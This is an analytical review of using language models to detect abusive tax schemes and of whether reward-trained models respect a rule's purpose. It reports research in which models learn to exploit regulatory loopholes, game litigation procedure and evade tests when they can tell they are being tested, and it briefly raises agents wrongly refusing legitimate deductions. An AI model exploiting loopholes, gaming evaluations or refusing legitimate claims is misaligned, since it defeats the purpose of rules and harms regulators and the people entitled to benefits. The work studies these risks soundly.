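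### Predicting who will win

Judges ultimately decide whether a tax scheme is abusive, so a tax adviser might only want to know how they will rule. Benjamin Alarie and other Canadian scholars have used machine learning to predict tax decisions, such as whether a court will treat a worker as an employee or an independent contractor. That question suits prediction because the same facts, such as who owns the tools and who sets the hours, matter in hundreds of cases.

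Abuse cases have less in common. The facts that lost Deans Knight its case mattered because of the purpose of section 111(5), and they would matter little in a dispute about pensions. A model that predicted from surface features might learn that taxpayers with complicated transactions tend to lose, and would then misjudge *Alta Energy*. American cases may become harder to predict too. The law firm Miller Chevalier, which acted for an outside party in *Patel*, notes in *Tax Court Decision Patel Clarifies Scope Economic Substance Doctrine* that in 2022 the tax authority relaxed its procedures for using the doctrine. The firm expects disputes with few close parallels in earlier decisions.

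LegalBench, a widely used collection of legal tests for language models, includes a task in which the model reads an extract from a Tax Court of Canada judgment and reports whether the taxpayer won according to the extract. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe this as predicting outcomes, but it tests reading more than forecasting. No published study appears to have asked language models to decide a set of general anti-avoidance cases.

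### A test built on *Deans Knight*

Canadian rulings would make such a test possible. Appeal courts follow the Supreme Court of Canada in treating the purpose of a provision as a question of law, which they decide afresh and separately from whether the facts amount to abuse. Researchers could score a model in the same two stages, first on the purpose it finds and then on its verdict. They could give it section 111(5), the surrounding provisions and the parliamentary record up to 2008, but would need to leave out later law, because the majority in *Deans Knight* thought it neither necessary nor right to consider a rule Parliament added in 2013 that treats some large share purchases as an acquisition of control.

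The model would then need cases of ordinary planning as well as abuse. These four would be a start.

| What happens to the loss-making company | Do the words deny the losses? | Does using the losses defeat the majority's purpose? | Does it defeat the dissent's purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old owners keep it and start a new business | No | No | No |
| A buyer takes most of the votes and revives the old business | No | No | No |
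| A buyer takes most of the votes and starts a new business | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A buyer takes most of the value and a veto, but few votes, and starts a new business | No | Yes | No |

A model that flagged every purchase of a loss-making company would get the second case wrong. Parliament let buyers deduct the company's losses to encourage them to rescue failing businesses, so a buyer who uses the deduction is engaged in legitimate planning, however much tax he saves.

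On the fourth case, a model that only followed the rule's wording would give the same answer as one that reasoned like Justice Côté, who looked for what Parliament intended. Researchers could tell the two models apart by adding evidence about Parliament's aims. Suppose they inserted a 1963 statement by the minister that the rule should cover anyone who gained a company's losses through a contract instead of through votes. The model that reasoned like Côté should at least reconsider its answer, while the literal model would not. If the statement said instead that Parliament wanted to attract investors like Matco, a model that had condemned the scheme on the majority's reasoning should now allow it, as the court did in *Alta Energy*.

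## What court decisions and legal standards offer as training data

The test built on *Deans Knight* has four cases. Training a model to recognise abusive strategies would take many more, each labelled with the answer the developer treats as correct. Legal institutions already produce such labels for their own reasons.

| Source | The label | Who gives it | Who decides which conduct gets a label |
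|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments on abuse | Abusive or not | Judges | Parties who refuse to settle |
| Agency rulings and lists | Condemned, or approved in advance | Officials | The agency, or taxpayers who ask |
| Amendments that close a gap | Conduct that the new words exclude | Legislators | Whoever noticed the gap and got a bill passed |
| Cases on broad standards, such as fiduciary duty | Breach or no breach | Judges | Clients who notice a loss and sue |

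### Judgments on abuse

Judgments are the richest source of training data because a finding of abuse usually comes with reasons. A finding of "not abusive" is harder to use. In Canada, where the government must prove abuse, a taxpayer can win because the evidence about the rule's purpose was weak, or because he got no tax benefit, in which case the judge never considers the purpose. Developers should record the answer to each legal question separately and train on "abusive or not" only where the court decided that question.

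Higher courts can also reverse a label. The trial judge in *Deans Knight* ruled for the company in 2019, so a model trained on his judgment would have learned to treat the scheme as legitimate planning. The appeal court overturned his ruling in 2021.

Another problem is that judges usually set out the facts after they have made up their minds. A judge who is about to rule against a tax scheme tends to describe its loans as "purported" and its payments as "circular". A model could learn to predict the outcome from those adjectives. It would then do well on other judgments and badly on a tax return, whose author calls the same payments "financing". Developers could avoid this by taking the facts from a statement that both sides agreed to before the trial.

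### Agency rulings and lists of condemned schemes

Blair-Stanek and colleagues took most of their 36 schemes from the American tax authority's published list of schemes that it regards as tax avoidance. A listing is one party's opinion, because the authority collects the tax and argues against the taxpayer in court. A court can also set a listing aside without deciding whether the scheme is abusive. In *Mann Construction v. United States* (2022), an appeals court did this for a life insurance arrangement because the authority had not let the public comment first.

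A list of condemned tax schemes contains no legitimate transactions. If a developer adds ordinary tax returns as the legitimate examples, the model may only learn to tell official notices from tax returns. Advance rulings are a better source. American taxpayers can ask the tax authority how it will treat a planned transaction, and they can withdraw the request if the answer is going to be unfavourable. The published rulings are therefore mostly approvals, and they come from taxpayers cautious enough to ask.

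In Britain, an advisory panel's opinions on tax avoidance provide labels that bear more directly on purpose. The tax authority must consult the panel before it applies the general anti-abuse rule. The panel considers the policy behind the tax provisions and publishes its opinions, with reasons, without naming the taxpayer. But the authority chooses which arrangements to refer, so the panel sees few that are plainly innocent.

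### Amendments that close a gap

When a legislature amends a statute to stop a scheme, it seems to be saying that it never wanted the scheme, and sometimes that is true. Suppose firms are caught moving the same insulation panels from house to house, which nobody had wanted to pay for, and the legislature amends the insulation law to require that panels stay up for ten years.

Suppose the legislature runs short of money and stops paying to insulate homes worth more than a million. Owners of these homes who claimed the subsidy earlier had insulated them and cut their emissions, as the law intended. A model trained to treat every excluded claim as past abuse would label their claims as abuse too. The two amendments look alike in the statute book because each takes the subsidy away from people who used to get it.

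Legislatures also amend statutes to clear up difficulties that courts and agencies have found, as He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) note in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. Such an amendment may not change what the law covers. Under Canada's Interpretation Act, an amendment does not involve any declaration about the previous state of the law.

Even an amendment that does close a gap supports both sides in a dispute about earlier conduct. Parliament's 2013 rule on large share purchases suggests that it disliked the trade in companies' tax losses, which fits the majority's account of section 111(5) in *Deans Knight*. It also suggests that Parliament thought the earlier wording did not cover such deals, which supports Justice Côté's dissent. So an amendment is better evidence of what legislators disliked when they passed it than of whether the earlier conduct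 was lawful.

Amendments can also affect more transactions than the abusive ones. Evelyn Gregory's scheme relied on a 1924 provision that let a company hand its shareholders the shares of a new company tax-free. Congress repealed it in 1934 and restored a narrower version in 1951. Between those years, companies with an honest business reason for splitting off a division also lost the tax-free treatment. A developer who used the repeal as a training label for abuse would put all of these companies in the same category as Gregory.

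The explanation that a minister or committee publishes with a bill can help sort these cases, subject to the usual doubts about legislative history. If no explanation was published, "unclear" is a reasonable label.

### Fiduciary duty as a source of examples

A fiduciary can follow every written term of his appointment and still betray his client, so cases on fiduciary duty contain many examples of conduct that complies with the written terms but defeats their purpose. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, gives a hypothetical example. A client tells an AI adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it takes enormous risks. She then tells it to maximise her chance of a comfortable minimum, and it buys her assets that look valuable but would collapse in price if she sold them. When she adds "and serve as a fiduciary to me", Nay argues, the phrase brings in a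 great deal of knowledge about what the adviser should not do.

Nay tested whether models could predict how courts judge conduct in fiduciary duty cases. A legal data company supplied more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 language model broke each opinion into steps and labelled each step with the court's view of the action in it. After discarding opinions that the model was unsure about, Nay had just over 500, with a median of seven steps each. Models were then given the situation and the action in each step and predicted the label.

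Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. A small model from 2020 scored 27%, a newer one 73%, and text-davinci-003, then OpenAI's latest, 78%. The models could also answer "unsure", but Nay scored only positive and negative items, so that answer was always wrong. This may explain why the oldest model did worse than chance.

The 78% is hard to interpret. The best-scoring model had written the descriptions and labels itself, and paralegals had not finished checking them when Nay published. Some descriptions also make the court's view easy to guess, such as one in which a bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments". Others begin with what the plaintiffs "allege". When deciding whether to dismiss a claim early on, an American judge assumes that such allegations are true, so a "negative" label may mean only that the conduct would be a breach if it had happened.

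Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on financial tasks in *FinTrust* and found that all fell short on fiduciary alignment and disclosure. *Loyal Agents* (2026) contains 10,298 examples of situations in which someone might exploit or manipulate an AI agent at its user's expense.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured the conduct of 17 models with openly available weights as they negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated client in 1,435 test scenarios. A model succeeded if it reached a deal within the client's limits, or walked away when no such deal existed, without exceeding its authority or revealing the client's secrets. Success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, and 48% of the agreements the models reached breached at least one duty. A simple program with hand-written rules succeeded 92% of the time, which shows that the task was possible, although Liu wrote the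 program knowing how the scenarios worked. Liu ran the models with their reasoning switched off or set low, which probably lowered their scores.

Liu's labels come from a program that checks the record of each negotiation, so they don't depend on who chose to sue. But the checks have gaps. The program counts a client's lowest acceptable price as revealed if the figure appears in the same sentence as words about a limit. An agent that wrote "We do have a limit. It's $425." would apparently pass, even though it had revealed the price.

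### Which disputes reach a judge

Judges label only the disputes that parties bring to court and do not settle. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that these litigated disputes are neither a random nor a representative sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee explain the model behind this claim in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

In this model, each side estimates how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard, and each estimate contains some error. From it, each side works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if

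**P(p) − P(d) > (C − S) / J**

- *P(p)* is the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, and *P(d)* is the defendant's estimate of the same chance.
- *C* is what a trial would cost the two sides together, and *S* is what settling would cost them.
- *J* is the amount in dispute.

Close cases reach judges more often than clear ones because the same disagreement about the facts creates a larger gap between the two sides' estimates of who will win. Suppose a tax authority claims $90,000 and a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 more in total than a settlement. They will go to trial only if the authority's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the taxpayer's estimate of that chance by more than 33.3 percentage points. If the authority thinks the case sits exactly on the legal line, it puts its chance at 50%. A taxpayer who places the case one standard deviation further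 in his own favour puts that chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If the authority instead places the case two standard deviations on the taxpayer's side of the line, it puts its chance at about 2%, and a taxpayer who is again one standard deviation more optimistic puts it at 0.1%. The gap is only about 2 points, so they settle.

The evidence mostly supports the general claim about selection. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed American medical malpractice files. It found that 10% of claims involving a real medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of claims without one. A study of the US Tax Court found that cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial, but a study of New York injury claims found little or no selection. The evidence is much weaker for Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that plaintiffs will tend to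 win about half of trials, so a developer can't assume that judged cases fall evenly on both sides of a legal standard.

In tax disputes, the authority often has more at stake than the taxpayer, because losing a case could help everyone else who used the same scheme. It therefore has a reason to settle its weak cases and fight its strong ones. A model trained on the resulting decisions might learn that schemes the authority challenges are usually abusive, but that pattern partly reflects the authority's choice of cases.

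The judgments also leave out crude schemes whose users paid up when they were caught, and schemes that no official has noticed. A detector would be most valuable for finding the unnoticed ones.

### From a balanced test to real arrangements

Suppose a developer builds a test from court cases, with 100 abusive arrangements and 100 innocent ones, and her detector correctly classifies 90% of each group. It flags 90 abusive arrangements and 10 innocent ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 90%.

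A tax authority then runs the detector on 10,000 real arrangements, of which 1% are abusive.

| | Abusive | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

Its precision is now 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. The detector is as good as before, but innocent arrangements now outnumber abusive ones 99 to 1. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to clear about 99.1% of the innocent arrangements.

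Whether an 8.3% hit rate among flagged files is good enough depends on how the flags are used. The detector would save an inspector a lot of work, because she would read 12 flagged files for each abusive scheme she found, compared with 100 if she picked files at random. But an authority that automatically penalized every flagged taxpayer would punish 11 innocent people for every guilty one.

A second detector with the same accuracy, run on the flagged files, would keep 81 of the 90 abusive arrangements and 99 of the 990 innocent ones, raising precision to 45%. This assumes the second detector makes its mistakes independently of the first. If the developer trained both on the same judgments, they will probably make many of the same mistakes.

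Real precision could also be better than 8.3%. The innocent arrangements in court cases looked suspicious enough to challenge, and a detector may clear an ordinary pension contribution far more reliably. At 99% accuracy on innocent arrangements, precision would be about 48%. Court cases alone can't show which figure is right. The American tax authority audits some returns at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and a similar sample would show how well the detector works on ordinary taxpayers. The sample would need to be large, because 1,000 random arrangements would include only about 10 abusive ones.

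### Agreement between models as a label

Experts' labels are expensive, so developers often ask language models to judge whether conduct obeys a rule. To study how far models agree on such judgments, He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude as rules, such as "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity". They then asked five models with openly available weights whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On a rule that a response must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, this happened in 94% of conversations, because the rule leaves unclear whether a response must recognise that right even when a user asks for, say, a pancake recipe.

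The researchers then told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, they tried 12 methods, one modelled on textualism, one on purposivism and ten on individual canons. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. The table gives averages over 5,000 conversations.

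| What the response must do | No method | Textualist | Purposivist | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

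Averaged over the five rules, the textualist instruction cut disagreement by 13% and the purposivist one by 12%. Both effects were small, and neither method was clearly better. Models that all agree to follow a rule's purpose still have to work out what the purpose is. The last column slightly overstates the benefit of the approach, because the best method for each rule was chosen after the results were known.

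Rewriting the rules worked much better. A single model applied each of the 12 methods in turn, so the experiment measured disagreement between methods, not between models. A second model revised five other rules to reduce that disagreement. Among the revisions that most of seven human reviewers thought kept the original meaning, the best lowered entropy, the measure of disagreement, from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. For example, a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule that they must not "promote or condone" it. A pancake recipe that doesn't mention torture now passes under any method. But the original rule arguably required a response about torture to speak against it, and the new one doesn't.

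One of the less successful revisions shows that a rule can produce consistent judgments without being correct. It changed the rule about long-term risks for humanity into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can agree quite easily on whether a response contains a song, but the song has nothing to do with the risks. He and colleagues accept that their method does not guarantee that a revised rule matches its author's intent, and they recommend that people review the results.

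Matco's deal in *Deans Knight* is a more serious example. Any panel of models would have agreed unanimously that nobody had acquired control of the company, so a developer who treated unanimity as proof would have labelled the scheme legitimate.

A model can also contradict itself when it judges the same conversation against one rule and against many. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) tested six models on a simplified version of OpenAI's published rules for its own models. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and said to try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but no breach when it judged all 57 rules together. The models were almost always more lenient with the whole set. Verdicts from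 judging the rules separately and together conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57.

Some of this might be good interpretation, since lawyers also read a provision in light of the rest of the statute. Liao and colleagues object that the models do it implicitly. They trained one model to make its verdicts on the whole set match its verdicts on single rules, and noted that the reverse would be equally valid. Either method would make a model consistent, but the two resulting models would often give different verdicts.

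Developers therefore need some labels from outside the models. Caputo suggests supplementing an AI system's principles with human decisions on varied cases that illustrate them. A panel of models could help choose the cases, because lawyers' time is probably best spent on arrangements where the models disagree. The lawyers should also see a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, or they would never come across a scheme like Matco's.

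## Whether a model trained for reward respects a rule's purpose

Some critics of teaching models law expect that a model could recognise an abusive scheme and still use it if its training rewarded results. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to score points under simulated regulations and counted the loopholes the models used. Their paper, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, appears to be the most direct test so far.

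### Regulations with the repairs removed

Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real regulations on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, and removed amendments that authorities had made after people exploited the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote another 20 around planted loopholes, and people checked them. The last 20 retell the GPT-5.1 systems in invented settings, such as a magical academy, so that a model cannot rely on what it has read about real institutions.

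Each system gives the model a role, the rules and a table of points. In one about social media, a user earns a point for every 1,000 views and loses 100 points if the platform suspends the account. The model writes a plan in prose. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, identifies which actions from a hidden list the plan includes, works out their consequences and adds up the points. The instructions ask for a high score and do not mention loopholes.

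Training lasted ten rounds, with six plans in each. When a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers' software wrote a new rule to close it, called a patch, and added it to the rules for the next round. Each plan earned a reward:

**R = e + q** if *e* is above 0, and otherwise **R = 0**

- *e* is 0 if the plan breaks a patch or is unusable, 0.5 if it complies but does not beat the best score so far, and 1 if it complies and beats it.
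- *q* is the plan's rank by score among the round's compliant plans, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The algorithm then subtracts the round's average reward from each plan's reward and makes plans with a positive result more likely. Suppose two of the six plans break a patch and the other four comply, with ranks of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the top-ranked plan sets a record. The rewards are 2, 1.17, 0.83, 0.5, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.75. After the subtraction, the record-setting plan gets +1.25 and the two that broke a patch get −0.75 each.

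The reward formula does not depend on a regulation's purpose, so a plan that defeats that purpose earns the full reward if it complies with the patches and scores well. The model gets some information about purpose from each patch, but only after it has exploited the gap that the patch closes.

### How much the reward training added

The researchers then compared the plans with the amendments they had removed, counting a match when a plan exploited the gap that an amendment had closed. The trained model's plans matched 61.25% of the amendments, and 90.85% of its plans matched at least one. The table compares these results with those from three ways of using the same model without further training, each with the same limit of 60 plans.

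| Method | Amendments matched | Plans that matched an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Writing all 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Asking repeatedly, with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |

The untrained model matched nearly 54% of the amendments by writing 60 plans, so reward training added only 7.5 percentage points. The model therefore had most of its ability to find these loopholes before the training, and asking for a high score was enough to make it use that ability. Reward training had no advantage on the planted loopholes in the invented settings, where the trained model found 52% and the untrained model found 61% by writing 60 plans at once.

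Reward training on one set of regulations carried over to others. A model trained only on the real regulations later found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than a model trained directly on the systems containing them. This suggests the first model learned something general about looking for gaps, although the figure comes from the best of several saved versions of that model.

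Outside evidence also suggests that reward training makes models exploit flaws more often. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, and a version with further reinforcement learning in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls this comparison suggestive and warns against drawing general conclusions from exploit rates measured in different ways.

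Some of the 61% may come from memory. In the drug patent system, the first patches followed the order of two real reforms, from 2003 and 2013, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that a model could help regulators find gaps early. That may be true, but the bills are public, so the model may have read about them. The planted loopholes are better evidence that a model can find a gap nobody has described to it.

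Four other open-weight models matched 46% to 52% of the amendments after the same training. These results show that several models find loopholes, but Liu and colleagues do not report how the models did without the training, so it is unclear whether the rewards taught them to.

### Heavier penalties and more rules

Heavier penalties made little difference. The researchers multiplied the points that the model could lose by up to 20, to a maximum of 2,000 for a suspended account. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them, probably because the penalty applies only if the platform suspends the account, and a good loophole avoids that.

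The researchers also tried changing the training, using three of the real regulations. With ordinary training, the model found 70% of the amendments to those regulations. The most effective change made the model's word choices less random, which reduced this to 57% by making its plans less varied.

Adding more patches had mixed results. The researchers extended the training to 100 rounds in five systems, and the models found between 12 and 65 different loopholes in each. The best scores all came in the first 50 rounds. Later plans often kept the same basic exploit and changed its details to suit the wording of the latest patch. Many patches blocked a particular way of earning points but left the underlying gap open, as happens when legislatures ban one tax scheme at a time.

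By the last round, no plans passed the checks in four of the five systems. The patches may therefore have been blocking almost everything, including honest plans. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much legitimate conduct the patches prevented, or try a general rule like Canada's, which would forbid any plan that defeated the regulation's purpose.

### Refusal and self-review

The model often refused when the researchers told it to "hack this system and find a loophole". It almost never refused when they gave it the points table and asked for a high score, although many of the resulting plans used loopholes. It also refused far more often when the planted regulations were realistic than when the same regulations were moved to invented worlds.

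These refusals are weak evidence of whether the model respected a regulation's purpose, because the request contained the word "hack" and a model can learn to decline such requests without knowing what the regulation is for. An official checking a draft regulation would have a good reason to ask for its loopholes, and the model might refuse. A better comparison would keep the points table in both versions and change only one sentence, which would ask for either "a plan that scores well" or "a plan that scores well by using a gap in the rules".

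The researchers also asked the model to review the loopholes it had found. It flagged only 37% of them as exploitative, and the rate varied widely between subjects. It did well on plans that contained explicit legal or ethical language but badly on those that relied on an unclear procedure or on how several rules worked together.

### Unused knowledge and missing knowledge

The model may have known enough to see that its plans defeated the regulations, but its training gave it no reason to use that knowledge. Or its knowledge may have been patchy, so that it found loopholes without recognising them. The first problem calls for training that rewards restraint, and the second for more examples like *Deans Knight*, with reasons.

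The 37% that the model flagged are the best evidence that it had knowledge it did not use. It wrote those plans when asked to earn points, then flagged them when asked for a review. But Liu and colleagues do not report how often it flagged innocent plans. Its flags would reflect real knowledge if that rate were 5%, but would be close to guesses if it were 35%.

The other 63% of plans suggest that the model lacked much of the knowledge. Those plans contained few alarming words, so a reader had to understand what the rules were for to see the problem. In another experiment, the researchers showed the model pairs of plans for the same task, one successful and one not, and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time and tended to choose whichever plan came first. If a model can't tell which plan will succeed, its choice of exploits probably doesn't come from understanding how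 they work. Reinforcement learning makes successful plans more common whether or not the model can explain why they succeed.

The model may also have failed the review for reasons other than not knowing the rules' purposes. In one system, a traveller earns points for flying cheaply, and the plans get round an airline's ticket conditions. Many people would not call these plans exploitative, even if they knew why the airline had imposed the conditions.

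Each explanation is probably right about some of the plans, and on these figures missing knowledge accounts for more of them. To help separate the two, researchers could add a sentence to the instructions telling the model to respect the purpose of the rules. That might prompt a model to use knowledge it already has, but it would do little for a model that did not know the purpose. They could also show the model each plan as somebody else's, mixed with innocent ones, and ask which plans the regulator would object to.

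### A regulator made of models

Gemini 3 Flash simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and judged the matches, so its mistakes could affect every stage. The researchers checked some of its work, and its judgments about matches agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs. In three of the seven disagreements, it credited the model with exploiting a gap when the plan merely did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes.

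Human checkers also accepted Gemini's reading of the plans about 90% of the time. For 18 of the 64 plans they checked, Gemini recorded no action because the plan described legitimate conduct that was not on the list. If honest conduct often earns no points, a model trained for points has little to learn except loopholes. Real businesses can make money by selling things people want, so the simulations may exaggerate how strongly rewards push a model towards abuse.

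Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage. They did not train closed frontier models, which companies now use for much of their agent work. Those models may understand purposes better, but they may also be better at finding loopholes.

### Procedural tactics in simulated lawsuits

An AI system can defeat a rule's purpose without having read the rule. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated lawsuits in which two players chose among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, asking the judge to penalise the other side, or offering to settle. One player was a small neural network that saw only 13 numbers, including each side's budget and the judge's tendencies. After training on 300 simulated cases, it won 74% of the time, counting a settlement as half a win. GPT-4o, without special training, won 43%, and a player that followed simple hand-written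 rules won 25%.

Badhe reports tactics such as document requests that drive up the other side's costs and moves that put it under time pressure. Courts order parties to exchange documents so that each side can see the evidence. The document requests followed the rules of procedure but did not serve that purpose.

The training reward explains much of this, because it gave the network 0.20 for each unit of extra burden on its opponent and subtracted only 0.01 for each unit of its own burden. On Badhe's measure of exploitation, the hand-written player scored highest, averaging 40.0 as plaintiff, compared with 15.8 for GPT-4o and 1.3 for the trained network. *LegalSim* is good evidence that procedural rules can be abused, but not that training for reward makes the abuse worse.

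### Ambiguous policies and apparent errors

An agent that seems to be dodging a rule has sometimes read it reasonably. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined τ²-bench, which tests whether customer service agents follow a company's written policy. Its airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets every customer change cabin. When a basic economy customer asks to pay for a better cabin and then change the flight, some agents agree and others refuse, but the benchmark accepts only one answer.

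Knowing the policy's purpose would help here. If the airline bans changes so that people who want flexibility pay for it, a customer who buys the upgrade has paid and should get the change. If the airline wants passengers with cheap tickets to stay on the flights they booked, the agent should refuse. The policy doesn't state which purpose it serves. A later version of the benchmark settled two such tasks with opposite answers, without changing the policy.

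Cao found 17 such gaps, 15 in the airline policy and two in a retailer's. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on them. Three models succeeded on 37% of their attempts at those seven tasks and 51% at the rest. GPT-5 had the largest difference, at 32% and 65%, although it was the strongest model overall. Part of the difference arises because Cao looked for ambiguity in tasks that agents had failed. Even so, an evaluator who counts every departure from the expected answer as a violation will misjudge some agents that followed a sensible reading.

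The retailer's two gaps caused no failures because its software rejected the second step of any doubtful sequence. The airline's software did not check whether a customer was eligible for a cancellation or compensation, so the agent had to decide. Companies can use software to enforce simple rules, but an agent needs to know the purpose of the complicated ones.

### Why fear of punishment may not be enough

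Governments mostly deal with people who don't care about a law's purpose by threatening to punish them. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, doubts that such threats will work on highly capable AI agents. Authorities could in theory disable an agent, confiscate its assets or bar it from certain activities. But developers may not want to build agents that respond to these threats if doing so costs them business, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and an agent's motives may differ so much from a person's that the threats have no effect.

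Abusive strategies pose a further problem. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI system the world's financial information and laws, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected the system to find new loopholes, some of them beyond human understanding. Kolt thinks that sanctions will "surely fail" in this case. That is a little too strong, because anti-abuse rules do impose consequences on schemes that comply with the wording of the law. Deans Knight, for example, lost its deductions. But an authority can apply such a rule only to schemes it notices, and if the only consequence is losing the tax benefit, a schemer risks little by trying. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, heavier penalties barely reduced the number of loopholes the model found, which fits Kolt's argument.

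Kolt's alternative comes from H.L.A. Hart's "internal point of view," in which people use rules as standards for judging their own conduct and not merely to predict punishment. An agent designed to treat law this way might also respect its spirit, but Kolt calls it an open question whether anyone can build one. Verifying that an agent treats law this way would be hard too, because AI systems often game tests and may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Kolt and colleagues also leave open which interventions would lead AI systems to obey both the letter and the spirit of the law.

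### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal for building obedience to the law into AI agents. It argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to give them "a strong motivation to obey the law". Such an agent would be loyal to its user but refuse illegal orders and illegal methods. The paper focuses mainly on government, where a human official may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, and an AI agent that obeys its user might not.

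Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the relevant law, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether such an agent should be a textualist or a purposivist, but do not answer. They also discuss having agents predict what a court would decide, which would leave the choice to the courts. That is sensible where the case law is settled, but for the Deans Knight deal, an agent would have been predicting judges who disagreed with one another. It would also have needed to know how sure it had to be that the deal was illegal before refusing.

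The problem is smaller for the core parts of criminal and constitutional law, where O'Keefe and colleagues most want strict compliance. Many courts hesitate to extend a criminal statute beyond its words, and an agent asked to commit extortion can recognize the crime without a theory of interpretation. Tax law and financial regulation are harder because much of the abuse there complies with the text.

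Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that an agent that follows the letter of the law invites gaming, while one that follows its spirit must rely on moral values, which the law-following proposal was meant to avoid. Matco's deal showed that gaming is a real danger. The objection about moral values applies better to Dworkin's theory, under which judges use their own sense of justice, than to interpretation in general. The majority in *Deans Knight*, for example, found a purpose for section 111(5) without deciding whether trading in tax losses was immoral.

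A purposivist agent could also apply its reading of a rule to many people at once. The workshop's participants noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and that automatic compliance could give rarely enforced rules effects that lawmakers never intended. A judge who misreads a statute's purpose affects the parties in front of her, who can usually appeal. If a popular AI agent wrongly concluded that a pension deduction was meant only for employees, it could refuse to claim the deduction for millions of self-employed people, many of whom would never learn that they were entitled to it.
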